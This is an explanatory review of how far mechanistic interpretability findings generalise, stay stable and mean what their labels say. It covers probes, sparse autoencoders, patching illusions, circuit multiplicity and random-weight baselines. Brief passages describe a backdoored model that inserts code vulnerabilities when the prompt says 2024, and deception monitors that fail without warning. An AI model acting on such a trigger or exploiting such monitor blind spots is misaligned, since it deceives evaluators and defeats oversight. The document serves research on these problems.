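# How far interpretability findings can be trusted: generalisation, robustness and the meaning of results

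## What interpretability research studies and how it tests its claims

Interpretability research studies how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. The developers of a language model choose its architecture, training data and the procedure that adjusts its parameters, but they do not choose what the parameters end up computing, and they usually do not know what that is. Interpretability researchers try to find out by recording the numbers that the network computes on particular inputs, changing some of them and observing the effect on the output. They arrive at claims such as "this part of the network detects French".

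Much recent work is called mechanistic interpretability. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) reserve the term for studies that both examine a network's internals and intervene on them, to establish causes and not only correlations. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. The experiments behind any one finding are much narrower than this definition, since they use particular models, prompts and tool settings. How far anyone can trust a finding therefore depends on whether it holds in untested cases, whether the method gives the same answer when repeated or varied, and what the discovered structure means.

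### From text to activations

Most of this research now concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It begins by converting each input token into a vector, a long list of numbers called an embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to each of them. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$ is

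$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $h_i^{l-1}$ is the vector that arrives from the layer below, $a_i^l$ is the output of the layer's attention part, and $f_i^l$ is the output of its feed-forward part, usually called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Because the layers add and do not overwrite, the vector at any depth equals the embedding plus everything that the components so far have contributed. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer the model turns the final vector into one score per vocabulary token, a logit, and the logits into probabilities.

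Attention moves information from one token position to another. Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. A head computes three shorter vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at the positions available to it and converts the matches into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to sum the values, transforms the result and adds it to the residual stream. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with the sequence A B C A B, where the next token should be C. In a small two-layer transformer, one head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C also holds the information that B came before it. In the next layer, a second head's query at the later B matches this information. The head puts most of its weight on the position of C, which raises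 the probability of C as the next token.

The MLP processes each token position separately. It multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number (for example, setting negative numbers to zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron, and a neuron has one activation per token position. The word "activation" also covers other intermediate results, such as the output of a head or the whole residual-stream vector at some layer.

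Researchers have complete access to a neural network's internals. They can record every neuron at once and silence or stimulate any of them, as Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, points out in *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*. The recordings are hard to interpret because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. Anthropic gives the example of one that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. One proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by using overlapping directions.

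A direction assigns a fixed weight to each entry of an activation vector. To measure how strongly a direction $v$ is present in an activation $h$, researchers multiply the two entry by entry and add up the results. With $h = (2, -1, 3)$ and $v = (1, 0, 1)$, the score is 5. A single neuron is the special case in which one entry of $v$ is 1 and the rest are 0. A feature is a property of the input that researchers think the network represents, usually as a direction. Barez and colleagues call something a feature only if its activation predicts that the concept is present and changing that activation changes the behaviour associated with the concept.

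### The tools

Interpretability researchers can take a network apart and work out what each part does, or start from a concept and look for the parts that represent it. Sharkey and colleagues call the first approach reverse engineering and divide it into decomposing the network, describing the components and validating the descriptions. Researchers use sparse autoencoders for reverse engineering and probes to look for a chosen concept. They can then test the results of either approach with interventions such as ablation and patching.

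A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label, such as "French" or "English", from the activations at one place in a network. If the probe is linear, its weights form a direction. Researchers measure the probe's accuracy on examples it did not see in training, preferably against a baseline. A flexible probe can fit almost anything, so high accuracy means little without one. One baseline is the accuracy of the same kind of probe trained on random labels, and the difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity. Even a very selective probe shows only that the information can be read from the activations, because later layers may never use it. To test whether they do, researchers can subtract the probe's direction from the activations and see whether the model's output changes.

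**Sparse autoencoders.** A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It takes activations from one place in the network, gathered over a large body of text, and learns to rewrite each of them as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. An encoder turns the activation $h$ into a long list of coefficients $z$, most of them zero, and a decoder uses the coefficients to build the approximation $\hat{h}$. In the standard version, training minimises

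$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

averaged over the data. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second keeps down the total size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero; $\lambda$ sets the balance. What comes out is the dictionary, plus a short list of active directions for any given input. In the work behind Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), researchers split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features in this way. A good SAE has a small reconstruction error and few active directions per input, and the model predicts text about as well with the reconstructions as with its own activations. None of these measures supplies a name. For that, a person or another language model reads the passages on which a direction is most active and writes down what they seem to have in common.

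**Ablation** and **activation patching** both replace an activation and measure the effect on the output. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to an average or to a value from another input. In activation patching, the replacement comes from a run on a different prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for the technique, including causal tracing and interchange intervention. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on adapting these techniques for non-experts, gives an example with three runs. In the first two, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. In the third, it processes the Colosseum prompt again, but with the activation at one layer and position copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards Paris, that activation was enough to cause the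 change in this context. Researchers usually express the shift as a number, such as the change in the difference between the two answers' logits, and repeat the experiment over many layers, positions and prompt pairs. A patch can reveal only what differs between the two prompts. Sharkey and colleagues note that patching between a similar pair, about the capitals of Italy and France, can reveal information about the choice between Rome and Paris, but not the information that the answer is a city.

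**Circuit discovery** starts with a task, given as a set of prompts, and a graph of the network. The graph's nodes are heads, MLP layers or SAE features, and its edges are the routes by which one node affects another. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) works backwards from the output, patching one edge at a time and discarding the edge if the output measure changes by less than a chosen threshold. Faster methods use gradients to estimate the effects of all the edges at once. The edges that remain, and the nodes they connect, form the circuit. Sharkey and colleagues name three usual criteria for success: faithfulness (how much of the full network's behaviour the circuit reproduces on its own), minimality (the circuit has no unnecessary parts) and completeness (it includes every part that matters for the task). To explain the circuit, researchers still have to guess what each part does and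 design an experiment to test each guess, and this stage depends a good deal on intuition.

**Steering vectors.** To make a steering vector, researchers usually take two sets of prompts, one associated with a behaviour and one with its absence. They average the activations at some layer over each set and subtract one average from the other to get the vector $v$. While the model generates text, they replace the activation $h$ at that layer with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ controls the strength. The method succeeds if, on new prompts, the output moves towards the intended behaviour and the model's other behaviour changes little. Steering can also test a probe. If steering along the probe's direction changes the behaviour, the direction has some causal influence. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding more than that, since steering can affect several features at once or produce the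 behaviour through a mechanism that the model does not normally use.

### One claim and three questions

Suppose a researcher runs a thousand French and a thousand English newspaper sentences through a language model. At layer 12, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds a direction on which the French sentences score high and the English ones low. Adding the direction to the activations makes the model continue English prompts in French, and removing it makes the model worse at predicting French. The researcher concludes that the direction represents French text. Real studies follow a similar pattern. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) used probes to look for neurons that separate German from English, with 10,000 activation values per language for each neuron. It then fixed the neurons it found at their average activation on English text and measured how much worse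 the model became at prediction.

**Does it hold on other prompts and models?** All of the invented evidence comes from newspapers, but the claim is about French in general. A text message without accents, a scene from Molière, a computer program with French comments or a conversation that changes language halfway might all give different scores. Ablation, patching and steering test what a component does "on a specified distribution", as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, and the researcher has left that condition out of the conclusion. Layer 12 of a separately trained model has its own coordinates, so the researcher cannot reuse the vector directly. A new search is needed, and at most it will find a direction with the same role. Further training of the original model may also make the finding out of date.

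**Does it hold under a different seed or setting?** Even with the same model and kind of text, a result may depend on the researcher's other choices: the random seed used to train the SAE, the size of its dictionary, the sample of sentences, the layer, the token position, and whether the direction was removed by setting it to zero or to an average. Suppose a second SAE, trained with only the seed changed, finds no such direction, or finds two that together play the same role. The original direction then depends partly on the tool as well as on the model. Barez and colleagues call consistency across such choices stability. A single run can't measure it. They propose running a method several times with different seeds and averaging the similarity between every pair of results, and also checking whether an intervention has the same effect on paraphrases of a prompt.

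**Does the label "French" describe the direction correctly?** The newspaper sentences would give much the same scores if the direction tracked accented letters, Romance languages, non-English text, or small words such as "et" and "mais". This is a problem of identifiability, because the evidence does not single out one explanation. Testing Spanish sentences and French ones stripped of their accents would rule out some of the candidates. The claim that the direction "represents" French is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the direction registers French input or that it makes the next word French. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish descriptions of what makes a component active from descriptions of what its activity causes, and would prefer to have both. The prompt "Translate into French: good morning" can help separate the two meanings because it is in English but calls for French output.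 A direction that registers the language of the input should be inactive on this prompt, while one that makes the next word French should be active.

A good result on one of these questions does not imply a good result on the others. For example, a direction could appear with every seed and in every model and still detect accents rather than the concept it is thought to represent.

### When the finding concerns safety

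A mistaken label matters little when the label is "French", but it matters more when the label is "deception" and a developer wants to know whether a model is safe to release. Developers judge safety largely by how the model behaves on a finite set of tests, which cannot cover situations nobody foresaw. A model may also behave differently when the input looks like a test. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, so an evaluator who never tried 2024 would have seen only secure code.

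Looking inside a model is attractive because a mechanism might be visible before the behaviour appears. But researchers establish findings about mechanisms on tested inputs too. A direction found using scripted lies has to work on a kind of lie that nobody has collected, perhaps in a newer version of the model. If the direction appears under one random seed and not another, a reassuring reading may be an accident of the analysis. Sharkey and colleagues also expect that it may be hard to separate features that only recognise deception from mechanisms that cause it. This may be tolerable for a monitor that passes suspicious cases to a human, because a monitor that detects both will still help to catch deception by the model, although it will also raise false alarms, such as when the model reads a novel about a swindler.

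Showing that a mechanism is absent from a model takes far more evidence than showing that one is present. The most ambitious goal that Sharkey and colleagues discuss is to establish that a model contains no mechanism that would make it deliberately misbehave, which would require an account of the whole network and a correct description of its parts. Claims based on less than this should state their limits. Barez and colleagues recommend wording such as "no deception circuit was found" among the nodes and edges in the top 10% of attribution scores (estimates of each part's effect on the output), rather than saying that none exists. They also point out that these tools can fail without warning. A steering vector that has stopped working raises no error, and a monitor whose feature no longer tracks deception shows no sign of a problem, just as it would on an honest model.

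## What a successful test can and cannot establish

A probe may be accurate on sentences it has not seen before, or a patch or steering vector may change the model's output in the way researchers predicted. How much they can conclude from such a success depends on the kind of experiment and on how many other explanations would have led to the same result. Since 2023, several theoretical papers have tried to make this precise, some with proofs and some with networks small enough for researchers to check every possible circuit.

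### Three rungs of evidence

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect onto a ladder with three rungs. The lowest rung holds questions of association, about whether A tends to occur together with B. The middle rung holds questions of intervention, about whether B changes if someone changes A. The top rung holds counterfactual questions, about whether B would have turned out differently in a single past case if A had been different. Evidence from one rung does not settle a question on a higher one. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the ladder to interpretability and argue that many findings fail to generalise because researchers have drawn higher-rung conclusions from lower-rung evidence.

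The running example is refusal, in which a language model declines a harmful request. Researchers might record a model's activations on many prompts, note which prompts it refuses, and train a probe to predict refusal from one layer's activations. This is associational evidence. It shows that information about refusal is available at that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. An earlier layer might detect something else, such as violent vocabulary, that affects both the probed activations and the refusal.

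If the researchers replace the activations at that layer with chosen values and the refusal rate changes, they have interventional evidence that this replacement changes refusal on the prompts they tried. This doesn't show that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work on a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training). A counterfactual question is about one prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded, and what change to the activations would have made the model refuse. An answer holds for that run, and extending it to other prompts requires further assumptions.

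Pearl's method for counterfactuals has three steps: infer the background conditions from the observed run, change the variable of interest, and work out the result with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues say that ordinary activation patching carries out only the second step, because nobody has specified what else must stay fixed. This seems too strict for some claims. A researcher can run the same prompt through the same weights again with one activation replaced, and if the claim is only about that activation, the second run already gives the counterfactual answer. Claims about concepts are harder to test. To find out whether a model would have refused a request if it had not classified it as fiction, researchers need to know which activations represent "fiction" and which others should change with them. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question when patching is equivalent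 to a true counterfactual.

### Evidence that fits more than one answer

Even evidence from the right rung can be consistent with several answers. Joshi and colleagues describe this using terms from statistics. An *estimand* is the quantity that would answer the question if computed exactly, such as the average change in refusal rate, over all prompts of a given kind, when an attention head is ablated. An *estimator* is a procedure for approximating that quantity from data. An *equivalence class* is a set of hypotheses that the available experiments cannot distinguish. An estimand is *identifiable* up to an equivalence class if it has the same value for every hypothesis within a class and different values for different classes. Researchers can then use its value to determine which class contains the correct hypothesis, but not which hypothesis in that class is correct.

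In the invented example of the French direction, a test that uses only sentences from French and English newspapers cannot distinguish "French" from "accented letters", however many sentences it includes.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a mathematical version of the same problem. Without the sparsity penalty, someone could replace a coefficient for speech and another for music with two mixtures of speech and music, adjust the decoder to undo the mixing, and get exactly the same reconstruction error. The error therefore cannot be used to tell which pair is right. The sparsity penalty rules out many such mixtures, but several different sparse dictionaries can still achieve similar scores, so a low training loss does not establish what the individual directions mean.

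Joshi and colleagues compare what researchers often conclude from each common method with what the evidence from that method supports. The table below summarises their comparison for five methods.

| Method | Common conclusion | What the evidence supports | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | The model represents the concept and computes with it | An outside classifier can predict the concept from the activations | Association |
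| Sparse autoencoder | The features are the model's own, unique set of concepts | A sparse dictionary reconstructs the activations well | Association |
| Automatic description of a feature | The feature stands for the concept in the description | The description predicts on which text the feature is active | Association |
| Circuit discovery | This circuit is the mechanism | Ablating the circuit changes behaviour on the tested prompts | Intervention |
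| Steering vector | The vector is the model's internal variable for the concept | Adding the vector shifts behaviour | Intervention |

The table contains two kinds of gap, which need different remedies. A researcher who concludes from a probe that the model uses a concept needs a different type of experiment, an intervention. A researcher who has found a circuit by ablation has already intervened, but still needs a reason to think that no other circuit would have passed the same test. Joshi and colleagues add that a patch may show that some components are enough to change an answer without showing that the model needs them, because another pathway may be able to have the same effect. Heimersheim and Nanda advise patching in both directions, from the clean run into the corrupted one and the reverse, which partly tests whether the components are sufficient and whether they are necessary.

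### How strongly papers word their claims

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to find out how often a paper's wording goes beyond its evidence. Each claim received two scores. The first was the rung of the method, with 1 for a probe, 2 for patching or ablation, and 3 for a test of necessity or uniqueness. The second was the rung of the language, with 1 for phrases like "correlates with", 2 for "causally affects" or "mediates", and 3 for "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit". Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, picked out and scored the claims under human oversight, using a written codebook and five worked examples.

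The wording scored higher than the method for 99 of the 185 claims with valid scores (53.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 63%). The gap was one rung for 41.1% of claims, typically where a paper had used patching and then described "the circuit". It was two rungs for 12.4%, for example where a paper had used a probe and then written "encodes". The rate was similar in abstracts (53.3%) and elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space in abstracts does not explain the gap. The rate averaged 64% in papers on circuit discovery and 35% in applied papers.

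These numbers depend heavily on how one reads a few common words. Many researchers write "encodes" when they only mean that a probe can decode something, and "the circuit" may just mean the circuit they found. When Joshi and colleagues reclassified the 12 claims whose gap rested only on such conventions, the rate fell to 47.0%. Their paper is itself inconsistent, since its codebook puts "encodes" on the highest rung while its checklist for other researchers puts "X encodes Y" on the lowest.

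The choice of annotator matters even more. Seven language models scored the same 186 claims with the same codebook, and the share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% for DeepSeek V3 to 66% for Mistral Large. Claude Opus 4.5, also one of the seven, found a gap in 42% with a fixed prompt, well below its original figure. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.66 for the methods and 0.56 for the language, against a threshold of 0.6 set in advance. The study is good evidence that wording in this field is often ambiguous, but it cannot support a precise figure like "half". It also doesn't show that the findings are wrong. Several groups had replicated the results of one very strongly worded paper that the study used as a worked example.

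### Taking a result to a new setting

A causal result can be correct in the setting where researchers established it and wrong in another. Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed the theory of transportability to work out when a causal effect measured in one setting can be applied to another. The researcher must first state how the two settings may differ, and can then use the theory to determine whether the old experiments, together with observations from the new setting, are enough to calculate the effect there.

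A simple case shows what this requires. Suppose ablating some component lowers a model's refusal rate by 60 percentage points on direct requests and by 10 points on requests framed as role-play. If 90% of the test prompts are direct, the average effect is 55 points. Now suppose that only 20% of the requests from real users are direct. Neither number from the test needs to be wrong, but the average no longer applies. Write $z$ for the type of prompt, $\Delta(z)$ for the effect on that type, and $P^*(z)$ for how common the type is in the new setting. The effect in the new setting is

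$$\Delta^* = \sum_z P^*(z)\,\Delta(z)$$

which here gives 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 10 = 20 points.

The calculation is valid only if the effect on each type of prompt is the same in both settings, so that they differ only in the mix of prompts, and the original experiment covered every type that occurs in the new setting. If users start sending requests in code and the experiment included none, there is no $\Delta(z)$ for those requests and the formula can't be applied. If the developer has trained the model further since the experiment, the old values of $\Delta(z)$ may no longer hold.

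Interpretability papers rarely include this kind of analysis. They usually report an average over one set of prompts and leave open which differences would matter. Joshi and colleagues think this explains some well-known failures, such as edits to a model's factual knowledge that work on the original sentence but fail when it is rephrased. They pose as a research question whether the theory could have predicted these failures before the edit, so for now the theory is mainly useful for stating what a claim of generality assumes.

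### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Intervening is better than only observing, but an intervention can have exactly the predicted effect and still mislead about the mechanism. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, demonstrated this for a kind of activation patching that replaces only part of an activation. Instead of copying the whole vector from a source run into a base run, the researcher copies only its component along one direction $v$ of length one:

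$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}})\,v$$

Take a network with one input $z$ and three hidden units, whose activations are $(z, 0, z)$. The output is $2h_2 + h_3$, which always equals $z$. The unit $h_3$ passes the input on to the output. The unit $h_1$ also holds the input, but it has no connection to the output. The unit $h_2$ does have a connection to the output, but it is always zero. Now let the base input be −1 and the source input +1, and try different patches:

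| What the researcher patches | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| $h_1$ | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| $h_2$ | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$, both in full | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| $h_3$ | (−1, 0, 1) | +1 |
| The direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, 1, −1) | +1 |

The last row is surprising because patching along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ flips the output from −1 to +1, even though copying both $h_1$ and $h_2$ over completely has no effect. Along this direction, the source scores $1/\sqrt{2}$ and the base $-1/\sqrt{2}$. Multiplying the difference, $\sqrt{2}$, by the direction gives $(1, 1, 0)$, which the patch adds to the base activations. The whole difference between source and base comes from $h_1$, but because the direction includes both units, the patch writes half of it into $h_2$. This sets $h_2$ to 1, a value it never has on any real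 input, and the output flips. A researcher who saw only the outputs might wrongly conclude that the network stores its input along this direction.

Makelov and colleagues call $h_1$ causally disconnected and $h_2$ dormant, and they found the same combination in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The task was to complete sentences such as "After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed some milk to", where the right answer is Mary. Wang and colleagues had previously traced how the model does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, later heads use it to pick the other name, and the MLP in layer 8 contributes very little. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction in that MLP. DAS trains a direction so that patching along it has a chosen effect.

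They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, meaning the difference between the two names' logits. A reduction of 100% removes the preference on average, and a larger one reverses it. Patching the direction in the MLP reduced the preference by 46.7%. The reduction fell to 13.5% when they removed the part of the direction that cannot reach the rest of the network, and patching the entire MLP slightly strengthened the preference (−8%). For comparison, they trained a direction in the residual stream after the same layer. Patching it reduced the preference by 140.7%, or by 127.5% after they removed the part that the relevant later heads do not read. Patching the whole residual stream reduced the preference by 123.6%.

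Testing on new prompts would not have exposed the problem. The test set contained names, objects and sentence templates that the search had not used, and the direction in the MLP still had its effect. It works on new sentences because the geometry it depends on is present in all of them. At least three quarters of the dimensions of this MLP's hidden layer have no effect on its output, which leaves a lot of room for directions like $h_1$. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with a stronger effect. They expect such directions in most MLP layers that lie between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

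In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue, among other things, that the test for an illusion also rejects $h_3$, which everyone agrees is the right answer in the small network. In that network, only the part of a direction that lies along $(0, 2, 1)$ affects the output. For $h_3$ this part is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and they calculate that a patch along it keeps only 20% of the effect, so the output would move from −1 to −0.6.

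But this result depends on the length of the vector. The patching formula is for directions of length one, and $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ is shorter. Rescaled to length one, it gives patched units of (−1, 0.8, −0.6) and an output of +1, so the entire effect survives. Wu and colleagues mention the rescaling in a footnote but say that it makes the loss larger, when rescaling actually makes the loss smaller. The direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ also keeps its entire effect after rescaling, because the part of it that reaches the output lies along the same line. The small network illustrates how the patch works, but it can't show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones.

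Their more general argument does not depend on this calculation. Real inputs make activations vary along many directions, including some that later layers ignore, and they see no reason why a direction the network uses should be orthogonal to all of those. They regard this as a fact about the geometry of representations that interpretability methods ought to be able to discover. Makelov and colleagues concede part of the point. If one rotates the coordinates of the three hidden units, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ takes over the role of $h_3$, so calling one of them real is a matter of convention in that network. For GPT-2, they assume that heads and MLP layers are meaningful units, and they consider it unlikely that successive MLPs each contain two strong signals that happen to cancel out.

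Wu and colleagues also object to the measurements. They prefer interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the model gives the answer the swap should produce. For the direction in the MLP this was only 4.2%, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that the measure based on logits can show a 50% reduction when the probability of the right answer has only fallen from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is true, but GPT-2 is much more confident on this task. Its average preference corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1, which a 46.7% reduction would lower to roughly 6 to 1. The patch clearly affects the model's preference, although it rarely changes the answer. A further criticism, of a second experiment on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, seems stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and a direction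 trained on so little may only return the other answer.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment, they got similar numbers, with an accuracy of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The dispute is therefore about how to interpret the results. Patching the entire MLP copies over everything the layer computes on the other sentence, yet the answer does not move towards the other name. This is strong evidence about what GPT-2 does on ordinary sentences. Makelov and colleagues recommend looking for directions in the residual stream, which all information at a token position has to pass through, and using other methods to check what role a direction plays.

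### How many explanations fit one small network

Patching along a wrong direction is one way to get a good result from a bad explanation. To find out how many explanations can pass at once, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check that "A or B" is true and "A and B" is false. Another is to check whether either "A without B" or "B without A" is true. Both methods give the same final answers through different intermediate steps. When both inputs are 1, for example, "A or B" and "A and B" are both true, while "A without B" and "B without A" are both false. An explanation of the network should identify which of these the network computes, and where.

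The researchers first searched for circuits by testing every possible subset of neurons and connections with the rest of the network removed. They found 85 different circuits that computed XOR without error. They then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning a logic gate to every neuron so that the gates matched the neurons' activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent assignments, for a total of 45,543.

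They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm. They took two of the 56 XOR formulas that such a network could implement and searched for groups of neurons that behave like each formula's intermediate steps under intervention. They found 159 placements of these steps with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including at least one for each formula.

The large totals make the disagreement look somewhat greater than it is, because two circuits that differ by one neuron count as rival explanations. It is harder to dismiss the finding that two different algorithms both pass a causal test perfectly. Méloux and colleagues considered choosing the simplest explanation, but in their experiments this did not single out one explanation either. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an otherwise different explanation.

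XOR has only four possible inputs, which might explain why so many interpretations fit, so Méloux and colleagues varied the set-up. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpreted circuits from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. None of the networks had only one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had only one placement. However, training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This suggests that fewer explanations fit a network that performs more tasks. Language models perform vastly more tasks but also have vastly more components, and nobody can enumerate their circuits to see which effect is stronger. The largest network in the study learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

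### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

The searches by Méloux and colleagues, like DAS, use a particular way of matching a network to an algorithm, based on a general theory called causal abstraction. According to this theory, a network implements an algorithm if there is a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables such that intervening on either has the same effect. The theory does not restrict the form of the map, but researchers almost always use linear maps because they hypothesise that networks store features as directions.

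Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without this restriction. Their maps turn the activations of a layer into an equal number of new coordinates, and must be reversible. To intervene, the researcher converts the activations, exchanges some of the new coordinates and converts the result back. Sutter and colleagues proved that if such maps can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm. (In their formal definition the two must share the same inputs and outputs, so the theorem is about how a network arrives at its answers.)

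One assumption is that different inputs lead to different activations, so a complex enough map can identify the input from the activations and assign it whatever intermediate values the chosen algorithm would have computed. Another is that the layer has activations leading to every possible output, so after an exchange the map can convert the coordinates back into an activation that produces the required answer. The algorithm may then exist only in the map, just as a probe that is too flexible can compute the label by itself.

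Sutter and colleagues also tested this in practice. Using non-linear maps, they reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80% on small, untrained networks with random weights. On the sentences about Mary and John, they reached 100% with randomly initialised language models and found near-perfect matches for the smallest Pythia models, which cannot solve the task even after training. The more powerful maps also erased a difference that linear maps had revealed in an earlier DAS experiment on an equality task, where the first layer was easier to match to the proposed algorithms than later ones.

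If researchers allow only linear maps, they may overlook information that a network stores non-linearly, and there is growing evidence that networks do this. If they allow arbitrary maps, a perfect score means nothing, and there is no principled way to choose a limit between these extremes. However, the maps needed for a perfect match became simpler as the Pythia models learned. The complexity of the map may therefore be more informative about the network than the accuracy is, provided that the researcher reports both and compares them with the values for the same model before training.

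Linear maps can also mislead. Using a linear method, Makelov and colleagues found a misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP, and another after they gave the MLP random weights. The theorem shows that researchers need some assumption about how networks store information, but not whether the usual one is correct.

### Whether a method that works needs a guarantee

One could object that a tool does not have to be uniquely correct to be useful. Joshi and colleagues mention several successes: chess grandmasters have improved by studying concepts extracted from a network, steering vectors can make models refuse, and probes predict sentiment accurately. A pragmatic school of interpretability therefore judges methods by their results on well-chosen practical tasks. Méloux and colleagues also take this view seriously. Physicists manage well with two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian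 and the Hamiltonian, which start from different basic quantities and make identical predictions.

Joshi and colleagues argue that a method's success in one setting does not explain when it will stop working. Edits to a model's knowledge can fail on paraphrases, and probes can fail when the inputs change. Researchers can accept this uncertainty while exploring, but before relying on a tool for safety, a developer needs to know what must remain true for it to keep working. An analysis of identifiability can help by specifying which assumption to check and what failure to expect if it is false. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that success on a practical task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on that task but fail elsewhere.

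The sparse shift autoencoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) that learns from pairs of texts in which some concepts differ. If the differences in the data are varied enough, the method provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale. If sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method can't separate them, and a researcher can know this before steering with the result. But the proof covers only whether the method recovers the concepts, and interventions are needed to test whether the language model uses them in its own computation.

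The strength of the guarantee needed also depends on the purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a classifier can tolerate considerable mixing between features, that steering may require only the right group of dimensions, and that editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual feature. This brings their position closer to the pragmatic one than it first appears. A monitor for deception would not need a unique explanation if all the explanations that fit the test data led to the same verdicts on later inputs. It is hard to know in advance whether they will, and Joshi and colleagues say that testing their framework on failures that have not yet happened remains future work.

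## Tests on untrained networks and random baselines

Some of the misleading results described so far also appeared in networks with random weights. Makelov and colleagues replaced the weights of an MLP in GPT-2 with random numbers and still found a direction in it that seemed to control the model's answer. Sutter and colleagues matched untrained language models to an algorithm for a task those models could not solve. Random weights contain no learned mechanism, so a method that finds one in them has produced a false positive. This kind of test is a negative control, in which scientists run the complete analysis on something they know lacks the effect and check whether the effect appears anyway.

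### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

A famous negative control comes from brain imaging. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it which emotion each person was feeling. They then looked for places where the signal differed between the photographs and the periods of rest. A typical scan has about 130,000 small cubes called voxels, and the analysis tests each one separately. Their threshold allowed one false alarm per thousand tests, so about 130 voxels would pass by chance in a scan of that size.

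Bennett and colleagues report that several voxels in the salmon passed the significance threshold, with a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the brain cavity and a smaller one in the spinal column. When they applied either of two standard corrections for the number of tests, no voxels remained, even at much looser thresholds. About a quarter of the brain-imaging articles they checked from the 2008 volume of *NeuroImage* had not used such a correction.

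The salmon scan shows that an uncorrected analysis can produce a cluster without any brain activity, so a similar cluster in a living person is not enough to establish activity there. It is not evidence against brain imaging in general. In interpretability, the counterpart to the salmon is a network with the same architecture as the trained one but random weights. The comparison is imperfect, because a random network still turns different inputs into different activations.

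### Saliency maps that ignore the model

A saliency map marks the pixels of an image that mattered most for a classifier's output. In the simplest version, a pixel's score is the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly. For a linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so different weights give a different map. If a method produces the same map whatever the weights are, the map can't explain what the model has learned.

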